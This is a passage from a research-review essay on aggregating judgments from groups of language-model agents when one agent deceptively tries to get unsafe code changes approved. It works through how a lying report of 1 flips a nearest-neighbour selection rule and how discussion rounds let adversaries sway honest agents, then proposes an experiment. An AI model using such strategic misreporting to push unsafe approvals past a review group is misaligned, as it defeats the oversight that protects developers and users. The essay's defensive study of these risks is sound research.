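Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on the honest answers being good. In a group of five with one deceiver, if every honest answer has a similarity above 0.98 to the correct answer, where 1 is the maximum, then the chosen answer's similarity to it is above 0.82. However, two code reviews can share most of their wording but reach opposite verdicts, so high similarity may not be enough when the group needs a yes or a no.

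The rule also offers less protection when honest agents disagree. Suppose the group applies it to the probabilities in profile B and adopts the report with the smallest total distance to its two nearest neighbours. The honest reports are 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.10. If the deceiver reports 1, the total distance is 0.45 for each report of 0.55, 0.50 for the report of 0.10 and 0.55 for the report of 0.05. The group therefore adopts 0.55 and approves the unsafe change. If the deceiver had reported its true belief of 0.05, the group would have adopted 0.05.

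Like the median, this kind of selection also ignores a lone dissenter, even one that has found a real flaw.

### Reporting before or after discussion

If agents report before they see one another's answers, a deceiver can influence the result only through its own report. In Lee and colleagues' last test, four of the seven agents were honest, and all four were right on every HMMT problem before the exchange. A majority vote at that point would have been right every time, whatever the three adversaries answered. Six rounds of discussion lowered the majority's accuracy to 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and to 10% with the confidence rule.

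In that test, the honest agents had nothing to learn from discussion. On MATH-500, where they often made mistakes, both the strong and the weak agents improved. Lee and colleagues don't report a majority vote on the first answers to those problems, so we can't tell whether discussion improved the group's decision or only the individual answers.

Work on groups of honest agents gives some support for having each agent answer independently first. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found that groups did better when each agent first wrote its own solution, and that long discussions reduced accuracy.

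Stopping there also prevents an honest agent from persuading the others. In the earlier example, only one of the five agents found the hidden flaw, and the group approved the change. If that agent could explain the flaw, the other four might lower their reports. A deceiver could use the same opportunity to explain away a real flaw, but an honest agent may be able to show the others a test that fails.

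Developers could also collect reports before and after discussion. If profile A's votes shift from 4–1 against the change to 3–2 in favour, the system can detect that two agents changed sides and send the arguments that preceded the switch to a person for review. A deceiver could still force extra reviews, but its arguments alone could not get the change approved.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies covered here compares probabilities, scores and votes under the same deceiver. Wang and colleagues come closest by testing six methods against the same attacks, but they included neither a majority vote nor a pool of probabilities, and their scores applied to written answers rather than to the claim the group had to judge. Zhao and colleagues collected numerical scores as well as rankings, but their unreliable voters answered at random. Ko and colleagues varied the number of adversaries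 in detail but always left the decision to one agent.

The missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Five agents review code changes that researchers already know to be safe or unsafe. One agent is a deceiver that wants the unsafe changes approved.
2. Before any discussion, each agent gives a vote, a score from 0 to 10 and a probability for every change. The order of the three questions varies, because answering one may influence the next.
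3. The agents discuss each change and then report again.
4. The researchers apply every rule to the same honest reports, including the majority vote, the mean, the median, the truncated mean, and geometric pooling with and without a cap. The deceiver knows which rule applies and chooses its best report for that rule.
5. They repeat the experiment with an honest agent in the deceiver's place.

For each rule, the researchers would count the unsafe changes the group approves and the safe ones it rejects. The reports from before the discussion would show what the deceiver can do with its own report alone. To measure the effect of its arguments separately, the researchers could replace the deceiver's report from after the discussion with an honest one. Any remaining difference from the fully honest group would come from the other four reports, which the deceiver's arguments may have changed.

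The sample would have to be much larger than in some existing tests. Zheng and colleagues' experiments used ten questions, so a single answer changes the result by 10 percentage points. Distinguishing a rule that approves 20% of unsafe changes from one that approves 25% would take about 1,100 unsafe changes per rule by the usual statistical standards, although testing every rule on the same changes should reduce that number. The sample should also include enough changes in which only one honest agent finds the flaw, because limiting extreme reports is most likely to do harm in those cases.
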